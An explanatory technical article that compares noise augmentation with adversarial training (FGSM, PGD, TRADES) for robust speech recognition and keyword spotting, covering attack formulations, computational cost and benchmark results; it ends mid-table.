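# Noise augmentation versus adversarial training for robust speech recognition and keyword spotting

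## What are the two kinds of training, and what is each meant to prevent?

Noise augmentation and adversarial training both change a speech model's training audio to make the model less sensitive to disturbances in its input. In noise augmentation, also called multi-condition or multi-style training, engineers randomly add background noise or echo to copies of the recordings, or change their speed, so that the model keeps working in places like kitchens, cars and cafés. In adversarial training, they add small signals computed to make the model make mistakes, so that it can withstand attacks that use such signals.

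Suppose someone says "stop" to a voice-controlled device in a café, and the device misses it because chatter and crockery cover parts of the word. Nobody designed that noise to fool the model, its effect would differ from one second to the next, and a bystander may have trouble with the word too. Now suppose the room is quiet, but an attacker has added a faint signal to the recording, choosing every sample so that the device recognises "go". A person still hears "stop" because the speech is intact. The error comes from the way this particular model responds to tiny changes.

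Random noise and quiet adversarial signals can each defeat a model that does well on clean audio. *AdaKWS* (2025) reports that a small keyword model's accuracy was 70.96% under Gaussian noise (a random hiss) of strength 0.01 and 41.34% at strength 0.03. In *Did you hear that?* (2018), Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava made a speech-command classifier output a word they chose in 87% of attempts. They changed only the least significant bits of some audio samples, and in their listening study this did not alter 89% of listeners' perceptions of the clip.

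### Keyword spotters and speech recognisers

Keyword spotting means identifying which of a few set words, if any, a stretch of audio contains. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) divides the process into three steps. First, the system turns the sound into a compact table of frequencies over time. A neural network then assigns each class a probability. Finally, the system uses the sequence of probabilities to determine whether a keyword has occurred. In the paper's example, the classes are "right", "left", other speech and silence, and the network assigns "left" a probability of 0.8 for a clip of that word. The system can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a keyword.

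Most keyword-spotting experiments use Google's *Speech Commands* dataset (Warden, 2018). It contains 105,829 clips of up to one second, recorded on phones and laptops, of 2,618 speakers saying 35 different words. The standard test has twelve classes of equal size: ten commands such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go", plus "unknown word" and "silence". Warden's baseline model labelled 88.2% of the test clips correctly, but only 46.0% of the words in a continuous ten-minute recording, where the model has to find where each word starts. Accuracy on isolated clips therefore overstates how well a device that listens all day would perform.

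Speech recognition transcribes free speech, so it can't simply choose from a short list of classes. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain how DeepSpeech, a recogniser with an open implementation from Mozilla, produces a transcript. The system splits the audio into 50 frames a second, and for each frame the network assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. A decoder then searches for the phrase that best fits these probabilities, merging repeated letters and dropping blanks. To produce a whole sentence of their choice, an attacker has to change the output for many frames at once, which is more than the single class an attacker has to raise above the others in a keyword spotter.

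The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference text. *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) gives an example with background noise in which "to their sorrow they were soon undeceived" was transcribed as "to their sorrow they were assumes under seats". The transcript has two substitutions and one insertion against a seven-word reference, so the WER is 3/7, or 43%. Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%.

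The standard corpus is OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*, about 1,000 hours of English audiobook recordings. Its test recordings are split into "clean" and more difficult "other" sets. Current systems make few errors on it. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) measured a WER of 2.0% on the clean set and 4.7% on the other set for a version of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser. It still made at least one mistake in about 24% of the clean sentences.

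Researchers state the loudness of a disturbance as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*, give the usual formula:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

$P$ stands for power and the result is in decibels. At 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise; at 0 dB the two are equal; at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Papers on attacks often report a different measure that is also in decibels. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the speech, so −31 dB means the perturbation's peak is about one thirty-fifth as high as the speech's. Pizzi and colleagues reverse the sign, so a higher number in their tables means a quieter perturbation. Zhan and colleagues wrongly list Carlini and Wagner's range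 as an SNR of 15 to 45 dB. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires checking which measure and sign each paper uses.

### The average case and the worst case

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Noise augmentation lowers the average loss over random corruptions:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[L(\theta, c(x), y)\big]$$

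The weights are $\theta$. A recording $x$ and its correct label or transcript $y$ come from the data $D$. The corruption $c$, such as café noise at a random SNR, is drawn at random from a set $C$ that the engineers fixed beforehand, and $c(x)$ is the corrupted recording. $L$ is the loss, $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average over", and $\min_\theta$ means choosing the weights that make the expression smallest.

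Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training in the form that later work has mostly followed:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

A maximum replaces the second average. The perturbation $\delta$ is a signal as long as the recording, and the condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no single audio sample may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Training uses the perturbation within that limit that raises the loss most. This worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it has to be recomputed as they change, which takes a lot of computation on large speech corpora.

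The adversarial objective covers random noise only within its own budget. Within that budget, the maximum loss is never smaller than the average, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial training as lowering an upper bound on the expected loss under such noise. A model could meet this objective perfectly and still fail in a café, because café noise usually exceeds a budget small enough to escape a listener's notice, and an echo or a change of speed is not a small additive signal.

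Success at the first objective does not ensure success at the second either, because a few disastrous perturbations hardly change an average if random sampling almost never produces them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, which had an error rate of 89.4% under their attack. Adversarial training cut the error to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The experiment is an early direct comparison of the two ideas, but it used images and a single weak attack, so the numbers do not transfer to speech.

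If the maximum loss in the adversarial objective is small, no permitted perturbation can do much damage, which Mądry and colleagues call a guarantee. Training falls short of this guarantee in practice because nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. It instead uses an attack algorithm that finds a bad perturbation, with no proof that it is the worst.

### What an attacker knows and wants

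In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each audio sample affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit audio and see the model's output, sometimes with confidence scores. Alzantot and colleagues worked in the black-box setting. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model's weights computes a perturbation on another model and tries it on the target. The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, whose designer knows the defence and tailors the attack to it.

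An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while a targeted attack must also produce the output the attacker chose. An untargeted attack can be serious for a keyword spotter, because a device that misclassifies "stop" misses the command. In transcription, a single wrong letter counts as an error but gains the attacker little, so Carlini and Wagner focused on targeted attacks and counted only an exact match with the chosen phrase as a success.

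### Four ways to find a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for every audio sample, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Each sample then moves by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. A one-second clip at the usual 16,000 samples a second receives up to 16,000 small changes whose effects on the loss add up. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired output and subtracts the step.

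Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the procedure in smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{t}$ is the recording after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ pulls back any sample that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved loss where FGSM overshoots.

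*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) compared adversarial attacks with random noise on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. With a perturbation budget of 0.001, FGSM raised DeepSpeech 2's word error rate from 10.9% to 34.6%, and seven-step PGD raised it to 46.4%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, ten times that budget, raised it only to 20.9%.

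On their other recogniser, a Transformer, FGSM at a budget of 0.01 raised the WER to 65.3%, while the supposedly stronger PGD raised it only to 22.6%. When they retrained the model without label smoothing, a common technique that softens the training labels, the order reversed, with FGSM giving 22.2% and PGD 58.6%. A low error rate under PGD can therefore mean that the attack worked badly on that model, so results from a single attack are weak evidence of robustness.

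The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen transcript. The attacker starts with a high cap on the perturbation's loudness and runs gradient descent on the sum of the perturbation's energy and a loss that falls as the output approaches the chosen phrase. Once the phrase appears, the attacker lowers the cap and resumes, until gradient descent no longer finds a solution. Carlini and Wagner tried this white-box attack on 100 recordings with ten target phrases each and succeeded every time, with perturbations whose peaks were on average 31 dB below those of the recordings. They fed the audio straight into the model rather than playing it through a loudspeaker.

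Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, then hid the perturbation under louder sounds that mask it. They kept the 100% success rate on full sentences and confirmed in a study with listeners that the change was effectively imperceptible. When attacks are this reliable, the success rate alone may not distinguish one model from another, and how loud the perturbation must be is a more informative measure.

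AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for testing the robustness of classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two versions of PGD that set their own step size with the white-box attack FAB and the black-box Square Attack. The tests measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. A published robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit, since a better attack may lower it. AutoAttack assumes a fixed list of classes, so it suits keyword spotting but does not apply directly to free transcription.

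### One transcript, two error rates

The output of a recogniser under targeted attack can be scored against either what the speaker said or what the attacker wanted transcribed. In an example from Pizzi and colleagues, a speaker says "but you know more about that than i do sir" and the attacked system outputs "yes my dear watson i have solved the mystery". The word error rate (WER) is 100% against the spoken words and 0% against the attacker's phrase. The defender wants the first number low and the second high, so a table that reports WER without naming the reference can easily mislead.

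The two can also diverge. Żelasko and colleagues trained DeepSpeech 2 with random noise and placed a vocoder in front of it. The vocoder is a network that rebuilds the speech from a compressed version, which discards some of the perturbation. They then ran Qin and colleagues' attack on this system.

| DeepSpeech 2 under attack | WER against the spoken words | WER against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|
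| No defence | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| Noise training and vocoder; attacker has no access to the vocoder | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| Noise training and vocoder; attacker has full access to both | 97.6% | 93.0% |

In the last row, the attack fails because hardly any of the attacker's chosen phrase appears, but the user still doesn't get a correct transcript. Someone worried about forged commands might call that defence a success, but someone who needs to know what was said would not.

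### Other uses of the word "adversarial"

Speech papers also use "adversarial training" for at least two other techniques, neither of which trains a model on perturbed inputs. In a generative adversarial network, one network learns to produce artificial data while a second learns to distinguish it from real data, and each is trained against the other. The vocoder in the table was trained this way, and Żelasko and colleagues use "adversarial training" for both this method and the defence against perturbations. In domain-adversarial training, a side network learns to predict a recording's noise condition or speaker group from a recogniser's internal features, while the recogniser learns features that prevent accurate prediction. This is usually meant to help the recogniser cope with unfamiliar recording conditions, so its purpose is closer to that of noise augmentation.

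The term "adversarial examples" can mislead in the same way. *GraphemeAug* (Zhang, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) applies it to synthetic speech of words that resemble the keyword, made by inserting, deleting or replacing letters in the keyword's spelling. A keyword spotter that learns to reject such words gives fewer false alarms on similar-sounding speech, but nobody has tested it against a perturbation computed to fool it.

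## How is each kind of training carried out, and what does it cost?

A neural network learns from small groups of recordings called mini-batches. For each mini-batch, the training program runs the recordings through the network to compute the loss (the forward pass), works back through the layers to find how each weight affects that loss (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights slightly. A complete run through the training data is an epoch. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both keep this routine and change the audio that goes into it. Noise augmentation uses ordinary audio processing, while adversarial training has to run the network to work out each change and therefore takes several times as much computation.

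### Adding noise, echo and speed changes

To add background noise, the program picks a noise clip at random, cuts or repeats it to the length of the speech, and picks a target SNR. It then multiplies the noise by a gain $g$ that brings the mixture to the target, which follows from the definition of SNR:

$$g = \sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}} \cdot 10^{\text{SNR}/10}}}$$

Suppose the speech has an average power of 0.01, the noise clip has an average power of 0.04, and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB. At 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, so the noise power must fall to 0.001, a fortieth of its original value. Power grows with the square of the amplitude, so the gain is $\sqrt{0.01/(0.04 \times 10)} = \sqrt{0.025} \approx 0.158$. The program multiplies every noise sample by 0.158 and adds the result to the speech.

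When a keyword clip contains silence, an SNR based on the clip's average speech power understates the SNR during the word. If the word fills half of a one-second clip and the rest is silent, the speech power during the word is twice the clip's average, so the true SNR there is 3 dB higher than the nominal one.

To add echo, the program convolves the speech with a room impulse response, which is a recording of how a very short click sounds in a particular room:

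$$x_{\text{room}}[n] = \sum_k h[k]\, x[n-k]$$

Here $x$ is the speech and $h$ is the room's response. Each speech sample is followed by delayed, mostly quieter copies of itself, as it would be in the room. The program usually applies the room's response before adding the noise, because applying it afterward would make the speaker and the noise seem to come from the same spot. To change the speed, the program resamples the recording. A ten-second recording played 5% faster lasts about 9.5 seconds, and its pitch rises by 5%.

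The label or transcript stays the same when noise is added, so a noisy "stop" is still labelled "stop". A listener must still be able to make out the word, so the range of SNRs matters. The training set of Aurora-4, a benchmark of newspaper sentences read aloud, mixes in six kinds of noise at 10 to 20 dB. Pizzi and colleagues drew from 843 recordings of music, speech and background noise in the MUSAN collection, at random SNRs. They also added echo to 10% of the files and played recordings 5% slower, at the original speed or 5% faster. Żelasko and colleagues instead added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.3, regardless of how loud the speech was. At the top of that range, the noise has nine times the power of the speech in the example above. The same noise gives a quiet recording a lower SNR than a loud one.

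Training often combines these steps with SpecAugment, a 2019 method from Google researchers. It blanks out random blocks of time and bands of frequency in the spectrogram, the table of energy in each frequency band over time. The network has to recognise the words from what remains.

Noise augmentation adds little training time. The CPU can prepare the next mini-batch while the GPU trains on the current one, and the number of passes through the network per batch doesn't change. GPU computation increases only if engineers keep the original recordings alongside the corrupted copies, because each epoch then contains more audio.

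### Training on perturbations the model is weak against

The simplest form of adversarial training uses FGSM, the one-step attack. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, set out the loop for each mini-batch:

1. Update the weights on the clean recordings.
2. Compute an FGSM perturbation of the input with the updated weights and add it.
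3. Update the weights again on the perturbed copies, with the original labels.

Researchers have used adversarial training to improve recognition in everyday noise on Aurora-4 and a similar benchmark, without testing it under attack. López-Espejo and colleagues describe this kind of retraining as a form of data augmentation, and its code looks similar to that for noise augmentation. However, a recording of café noise stays useful throughout training, while a perturbation computed for earlier weights may have no effect on the updated network.

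PGD replaces step 2 with a loop. In *VIC-KD*, Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) trained small keyword spotters with a budget of 0.0015, a step of 0.0003 and ten steps. An audio sample whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge of the budget after five steps, since $5 \times 0.0003 = 0.0015$. The other five steps affect only samples whose gradient changes sign, and ten steps are just enough to cross from one edge to the other. After the loop, the program updates the weights on the result and starts again with the next mini-batch. Guimarães and colleagues also put noise, echo and speed changes into the same training run, so engineers can use both methods together.

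In speech work, a step size of one fifth of the perturbation budget is common. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) took ten steps of this size with a budget of 0.002, and weighted the clean and perturbed recordings equally in the loss (*Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*).

The perturbation budget can vary during training. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, drew a new budget at random between 0.0001 and 0.02 to train their recogniser on perturbations of very different sizes.

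### TRADES: a penalty for changing the answer

Ordinary adversarial training asks for the correct answer on the perturbed input. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, asks for the correct answer on the clean input and for the same output on the perturbed one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

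$p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$, is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a two-class spotter gives "stop" 0.9 and "go" 0.1 on the clean clip. If a perturbation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is about 0.23. If it swaps them, so that the spotter outputs "go", the penalty is about 1.76.

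The number $\beta$ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy on clean speech, which makes the trade-off explicit and lets engineers tune it. A small $\beta$ gives a result close to plain training, while with a large one the network may make more errors on clean clips in exchange for steadier output.

The inner loop runs PGD on the penalty instead of the loss and doesn't use the label. It has to start from a small random perturbation, because without one the two outputs are identical and the gradient of the penalty is zero. Guimarães and colleagues used TRADES for the adversarially trained spotters they compared with their own method. The formula suits keyword spotting well because a spotter outputs one list of probabilities per clip. A recogniser outputs many such lists for a sentence, so engineers have to decide which to compare.

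### Perturbing the waveform or the features

Adversarial training can perturb either the audio samples or the features that most speech models compute from them, typically a log-scale spectrogram. Sun and colleagues perturbed the features, which is simpler because the backward pass can stop there and the perturbed features don't have to match any real sound. This is a reasonable choice for training meant to help with noise.

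Attackers normally have to submit audio, however, and adversarial training mostly perturbs the waveform. The gradient must then pass back through the feature calculation, so every stage of that calculation must be differentiable. Żelasko and colleagues had to adjust their Transformer's feature extraction for this.

Perturbing the features and then converting them to audio is a poor substitute for perturbing the waveform, because features omit some of the information in the audio. A spectrogram, for example, usually lacks phase, the position of each wave within its cycle, so a program has to estimate it or take it from the original recording. *WaveGuard* (2021) found that rebuilding audio from a spectrogram distorted it enough to change the features a recogniser computed from it. In a listening test in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017), ten people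 heard speech with adversarial perturbations in the waveform and speech rebuilt from unperturbed features. The perturbed waveforms sounded closer to natural speech.

Budgets for the two approaches are in different units. Sun and colleagues used 0.3 on the features for Aurora-4, and Guimarães and colleagues used 0.0015 on the waveform. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes an attack on a four-word keyword spotter with a budget of 50 on the spectrogram. The attack cut the spotter's accuracy from 99% to zero, and it still worked after conversion to audio and back. The numbers alone are not enough to rank the three budgets by strength, because the first two cap the change to each value separately, while the 50 is a Euclidean length that combines changes across the whole spectrogram. For example, changing 10,000 spectrogram values by 0.5 each gives a length of exactly 50.

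Even a waveform cap and a feature cap of the same kind can't be converted into each other, because the waveform cap allows large changes to the features of quiet passages and hardly any to those of loud ones. If a feature is the natural logarithm of energy, adding 0.3 to it multiplies the energy by 1.35 in both a loud vowel and a pause. A waveform perturbation of 0.0015 can change the total energy of a vowel with a typical amplitude of 0.1 by at most 3%. In a pause where the background has an amplitude of 0.0005, the same perturbation multiplies the energy by about ten, which adds 2.3 on the logarithmic scale.

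*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) measures every perturbation in both the audio and the spectrogram. One of its attacks made a small change to the audio but a large change to the spectrogram, a difference that neither measurement alone would have shown.

Some researchers tie the budget to the loudness of each recording. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, require an SNR of at least 27 dB in their tests, which gives a cap of

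$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{10^{27/10}}}$$

For speech with a power of 0.01, this is about 0.0045, three times the keyword-spotting budget above. Training used a larger budget, at 22 dB, because training perturbations don't have to be imperceptible and the larger size makes up for a weaker ten-step attack.

### Counting the passes

Plain training and noise augmentation each need one forward and backward pass per mini-batch. FGSM training needs two, one to find the perturbation and one to update the weights. Ten-step PGD training needs eleven. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) counts passes the same way. Training on the clean recordings as well adds another pass to PGD training. FGSM training may not need the extra pass, because one backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the input. However, the loop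 that Sun and colleagues give updates the weights first, so it needs three passes.

Measured times are somewhat lower than this count suggests. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two speech recognisers on about 30 hours of Polish speech, using one consumer graphics card. For Whisper-Medium, an epoch took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.91 hours with ten-step adversarial fine-tuning, 6.9 times as long. For wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from Meta, the times were 0.14 and 1.00 hours. Memory use rose only slightly, from 17.2 to 18.9 GB for Whisper.

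The gap probably exists because the ten attack steps don't need gradients for the weights. If the forward pass, the gradient for the input and the gradients for the weights each take one unit of time, plain training takes three units and ten-step PGD takes $10 \times 2 + 3 = 23$, or 7.7 times as much. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) gives the usual ratio as about ten.

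A sevenfold increase in training time is a serious problem for a recogniser but hardly matters for a keyword spotter with fewer than 100,000 weights and one-second clips. At the speed Nafez and colleagues measured, one epoch on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, the usual training set for recognisers, would take Whisper-Medium about 93 hours on that card instead of 13. Joshi and colleagues trained their recogniser for 20 epochs.

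Longer audio requires more computation in every pass. A 15-second sentence has 240,000 samples, fifteen times as many as a keyword clip, and the perturbation is just as long. A Transformer compares every frame with every other, and the computation for these comparisons grows with the square of the length. Long recordings also take up more of the card's memory, so Nafez and colleagues could fit only four at a time with Whisper.

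The loss also takes more computation for speech recognition than for keyword spotting. A keyword spotter's loss depends on one probability per clip. DeepSpeech's loss sums the probabilities of every way of aligning the transcript's letters with the audio frames, and Whisper's covers a series of predictions, each among more than 50,000 text tokens. PGD repeats this calculation at every step.

Recognisers respond to perturbations in a very non-linear way, which makes it risky to save computation by cutting the number of attack steps. When Carlini and Wagner followed the FGSM direction towards a chosen phrase, DeepSpeech's loss fell quickly at first but then levelled off, and the single step failed to produce the phrase. FGSM did cause untargeted errors, which are all that most adversarial training needs, but iterative attacks caused them with less distortion.

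A recogniser trained on such perturbations from the start also tends not to settle on good weights. Joshi and colleagues therefore started with a recogniser already trained on clean speech and fine-tuned it with seven-step PGD at a tenth of the original learning rate. They also put a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the perturbation, in front of the recogniser and trained it on a stored set of attacks with up to 200 steps each. They note that computing such strong attacks during training could have taken months. Using stored attacks saved time, but the denoiser trained this way failed against an adaptive attack.

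### When one-step training only looks robust

FGSM training costs about a fifth as many passes as ten-step PGD, and a test with FGSM can make it look like a bargain. Pal and colleagues checked this on a network that identifies which of 251 LibriSpeech speakers is talking. It is a different task from keyword spotting, but also a choice from a fixed list, with perturbations in the waveform. They attacked each version with the same budget of 0.002:

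| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 10-step PGD | Under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.55% | 6.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 97.64% | 57.04% | 14.86% | 9.59% |
| Ten-step PGD | 97.30% | 88.78% | 78.22% | 75.55% |

The FGSM-trained network gave correct answers more than half the time under FGSM, but less than one time in ten under 40 steps of PGD, so testing only with FGSM would overstate its robustness. The PGD-trained network held up against an attack with four times as many steps as the one used in its training, and it lost almost no more clean accuracy than the FGSM-trained network. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) also found FGSM training to be the weakest of the defences it tested.

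FGSM relies on a single gradient, measured at the original recording. A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples by becoming less sensitive over the whole range of allowed perturbations. It can also do so by developing sharp bends in its loss close to each training example, so that the gradient measured there no longer points to a damaging input. Researchers call this gradient masking. PGD can still find damaging inputs despite these bends because it measures the gradient repeatedly.

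*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked gradient masking in an image classifier. Early in FGSM training, FGSM and PGD attacks raised the loss by similar amounts, but once masking began, PGD raised it far more than FGSM did. With PGD training, the gap stayed small throughout.

*SORA* (2026) describes how robustness to PGD can drop to 0% within a few epochs while robustness to FGSM rises sharply, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Starting each FGSM step from a random point within the budget often prevents it, but *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier, 2020) notes that this works only with certain step sizes. In that paper's image experiments, networks trained this way often resisted gradient-based attacks but had no resistance to a gradient-free one. A short PGD test on held-out recordings after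 every epoch detects the sudden collapse, and a gradient-free attack at the end of training detects networks that resist only gradient-based attacks.

### Cheaper methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made one-step training much more dependable, at least for images. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same networks with more than twenty methods, with no extra data, and tested them with AutoAttack. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

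| Method | Training time | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,996 s | 37.3% |
| FreeAT | 1,979 s | 44.3% |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 50.0% |
| PGD | 6,954 s | 44.3% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 50.5% |

FreeAT (2019) replays each mini-batch several times and uses each backward pass both to improve the perturbation and to update the weights. LIET (2025) is a one-step method that removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. It nearly matches the best PGD result while taking 37% as long. ELLE, another fast method, was less reliable. It averaged 32.5% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one run must have failed badly.

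*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an early sign of such a collapse is the appearance of *abnormal* perturbations, which are training examples on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A penalty that limits them prevented the collapse with almost no extra computation.

Other methods keep PGD but reduce the computation it needs. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) perturbs only the most informative examples in each mini-batch and reports robustness close to that of full PGD on two image datasets. When a quarter of the examples are perturbed, ten-step training drops from eleven passes per batch to the equivalent of 3.5. The reduction is less than three quarters because the weight update takes as much computation as before. The method in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial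 Attacks* skips redundant calculations within the attack and gets comparable results on images and graphs with 30% of the original computation.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) removes the inner loop and takes about as long as 2.8 PGD steps, but its timings come from handwritten digits. Methods that train only a small set of added weights, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews, mainly save memory, because the gradient still has to pass through the whole network to reach the input.

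Keyword spotting is similar enough to these image tasks that the one-step methods are worth trying. Recognisers are a harder case. The newest method for them, from Nafez and colleagues, adds perturbations computed partly on the public model that a private recogniser was fine-tuned from, since an outside attacker is likely to start from that model. The full method takes 5.20 hours per epoch for Whisper-Medium, 1.8 times as long as standard adversarial fine-tuning and about twelve times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. The finished recogniser runs as fast as before.

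## Which kind of training helps more with everyday noise?

For a model trained only on clean speech, adding recorded noise to the training data usually helps more than adversarial training. In a 2025 test, it more than halved the error rate of the best keyword spotters in noise. Adversarial examples, which are training inputs altered to mislead the model, have mostly helped when added to training data that already contains noise. In that setting, they removed another 5% to 14% of a speech recogniser's errors, and sometimes more in keyword spotting. Both methods can be used without losing much accuracy on clean speech.

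### What recorded noise does on its own

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained more than 300 keyword models on Google's Speech Commands dataset. They trained each of 40 networks, with between 20,000 and 37 million weights, on five versions of the same recordings. One version was the original audio, and another used SpecAugment with speed changes. The other three added vehicle and engine noise, explosions and gunshots, or both, at random SNRs between −5 and 25 dB.

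They then tested the models on clean clips and on clips with noise at 5 dB. The noise came from the noise recordings used in training, from other recordings of similar sounds, or from the MUSAN collection, which is less like the training noise. They also used two test sets with no added noise but with other speakers and recording conditions: spoken digits from Texas Instruments (TI), and digits, "yes" and "no" from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings.

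Baranger and Maison compare each kind of training with clean training on two measures:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(x_i'-x_i)+(y_i'-y_i)\big] \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|x_i-y_i|}{|x_i'-y_i'|} - 1$$

Here $x_i$ is the accuracy of model $i$ on clean clips after clean training, $y_i$ is its accuracy on the harder test set, and the primes mark the same model after the other kind of training. $N$ is 40. $F$, or "Fairness", adds the gain on clean clips to the gain on the harder ones, and has nothing to do with the treatment of different groups of people. $R$, or "Robustness", measures how far the gap between the two accuracies has narrowed. Suppose noise training raises a model from 95% to 96% on clean clips and from 75% to 91% on noisy ones. Its term in the average $F$ is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Its gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, a ratio of 4, and subtracting 1 gives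 its term in $R$, which is 3.

These are the values of $F$:

| Change to the training audio | Noise from training | Similar noise | MUSAN noise | TI speakers | Common Voice speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAugment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Vehicle and engine noise | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Explosions and gunshots | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.008 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Both kinds of noise | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

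Noise training helped most when the test noise resembled the training noise. Models trained on explosions and gunshots, which are short and leave much of a clip untouched, showed almost no benefit with MUSAN noise. Baranger and Maison conclude that training on these sounds together with vehicle and engine noise works best. This holds for $R$ in familiar kinds of noise, where the combination reached 4.38 and 2.95. With MUSAN noise, however, training on vehicle and engine noise alone did better on both measures.

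On new speakers, every kind of noise training lowered $F$. The values of $R$ on Common Voice were still positive, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than Baranger and Maison take it to be, because the gap can also narrow when accuracy falls. The value for vehicle and engine noise, 30.41, is far above the other two (0.90 and 2.20), probably because a few models had almost no gap left.

The error rates of the best models are easier to interpret:

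| Training and input | Clean | Noise from training | Similar noise | MUSAN noise | TI | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
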